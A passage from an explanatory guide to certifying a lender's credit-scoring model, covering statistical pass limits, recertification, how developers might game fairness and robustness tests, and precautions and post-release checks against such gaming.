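The limits of 460 and 30 are lower than 5% of 10,000 and 1% of 4,120 because the lender wants 95% confidence that the error rates for future applicants will stay within 5% and 1%. The explanations row relaxes the original specification, which required four fields to be enough for every refusal. When four fields are not enough, loan officers can write the letters by hand. The lender should repeat its study of whether applicants can use the explanations if the form of the explanations changes, but not otherwise.

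A model exactly as accurate as the old scorecard passes the accuracy test 89% of the time, and a model with a 2-point gap passes the fairness test 95% of the time. If the results are independent, a model that meets both descriptions passes both tests about 85% of the time, so the lender should expect to reject roughly one such model in seven by chance. With 13,000 cases instead of 10,000, a model exactly as accurate as the old scorecard would pass the accuracy test 95% of the time.

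After an unclear result, people are tempted to collect more data and test again. The lender should decide before the first test whether to allow this. If it does, it should either divide the 5% risk between the two tests or use a betting test. If the old scorecard treats people badly, each month of keeping it does harm, so the lender should also set a date for replacing it.

The person who signs off should be accountable for a false pass and should not be the model's developer. The signature should cover the limit, the reasons for it and the result, so that a later reader can challenge any of them.

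Every test should run again after each retraining. Levy and Perl would also repeat certification, with the same limits, when the conditions of use change. For the lender, such changes include a new type of applicant, a new way of checking income (which may change ε) and a move to different hardware or number formats. The lender should compare each month's applications with those in the test set, and rerun the tests on recent cases if the mix has changed. Accuracy is the hardest property to recheck because the lender has to wait to see whether loans are repaid, but missed first payments can give an earlier warning.

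### Tuning to the pass mark

Once developers know the pass mark, they can meet it in ways that harm the people the fairness measure is meant to protect. The earlier model approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B. A developer could cut the gap to 3 points by approving 60 randomly chosen people from the 920 the model refuses in group B, but about 53 of the 60 would default.

Other tests have similar loopholes. A developer can train a model whose decisions stay the same when income changes by 2.0% but often flip at 2.1%. A system can meet a limit on wrong automatic decisions by referring every hard case to a loan officer.

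Several precautions limit this. The lender can pair measures that are hard to game together, such as the approval gap and the default rate in each group, or the error rate and the share of referrals. It can measure robustness at several radii and report all the results, which would reveal a sudden change just beyond the official radius. A separate team can keep the test cases, limit the number of attempts and replace the cases regularly. The lender should set every limit before anyone sees a result, because a manager who has already announced a release date is likely to justify a result over the limit, such as 5.3 points.

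Developers need to see the limits so they know what to aim for. If a limit measures what the lender cares about, they should work towards it.

The last safeguard is to check what happens after release. Suppose 6% of the people the model approved in the test had defaulted, but 8% of its first 2,000 real borrowers do. With about 5,900 approvals in the test, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Either the developers tuned the model to the test or the applicants have changed. To tell which, the lender can check the default rate among borrowers whom the old scorecard would also have approved. If that rate has risen as much as the overall rate since the test, the applicants have probably changed. If it has barely changed, the extra defaults come from people whom only the new model approved, and the lender should investigate whether the model was tuned to the test.
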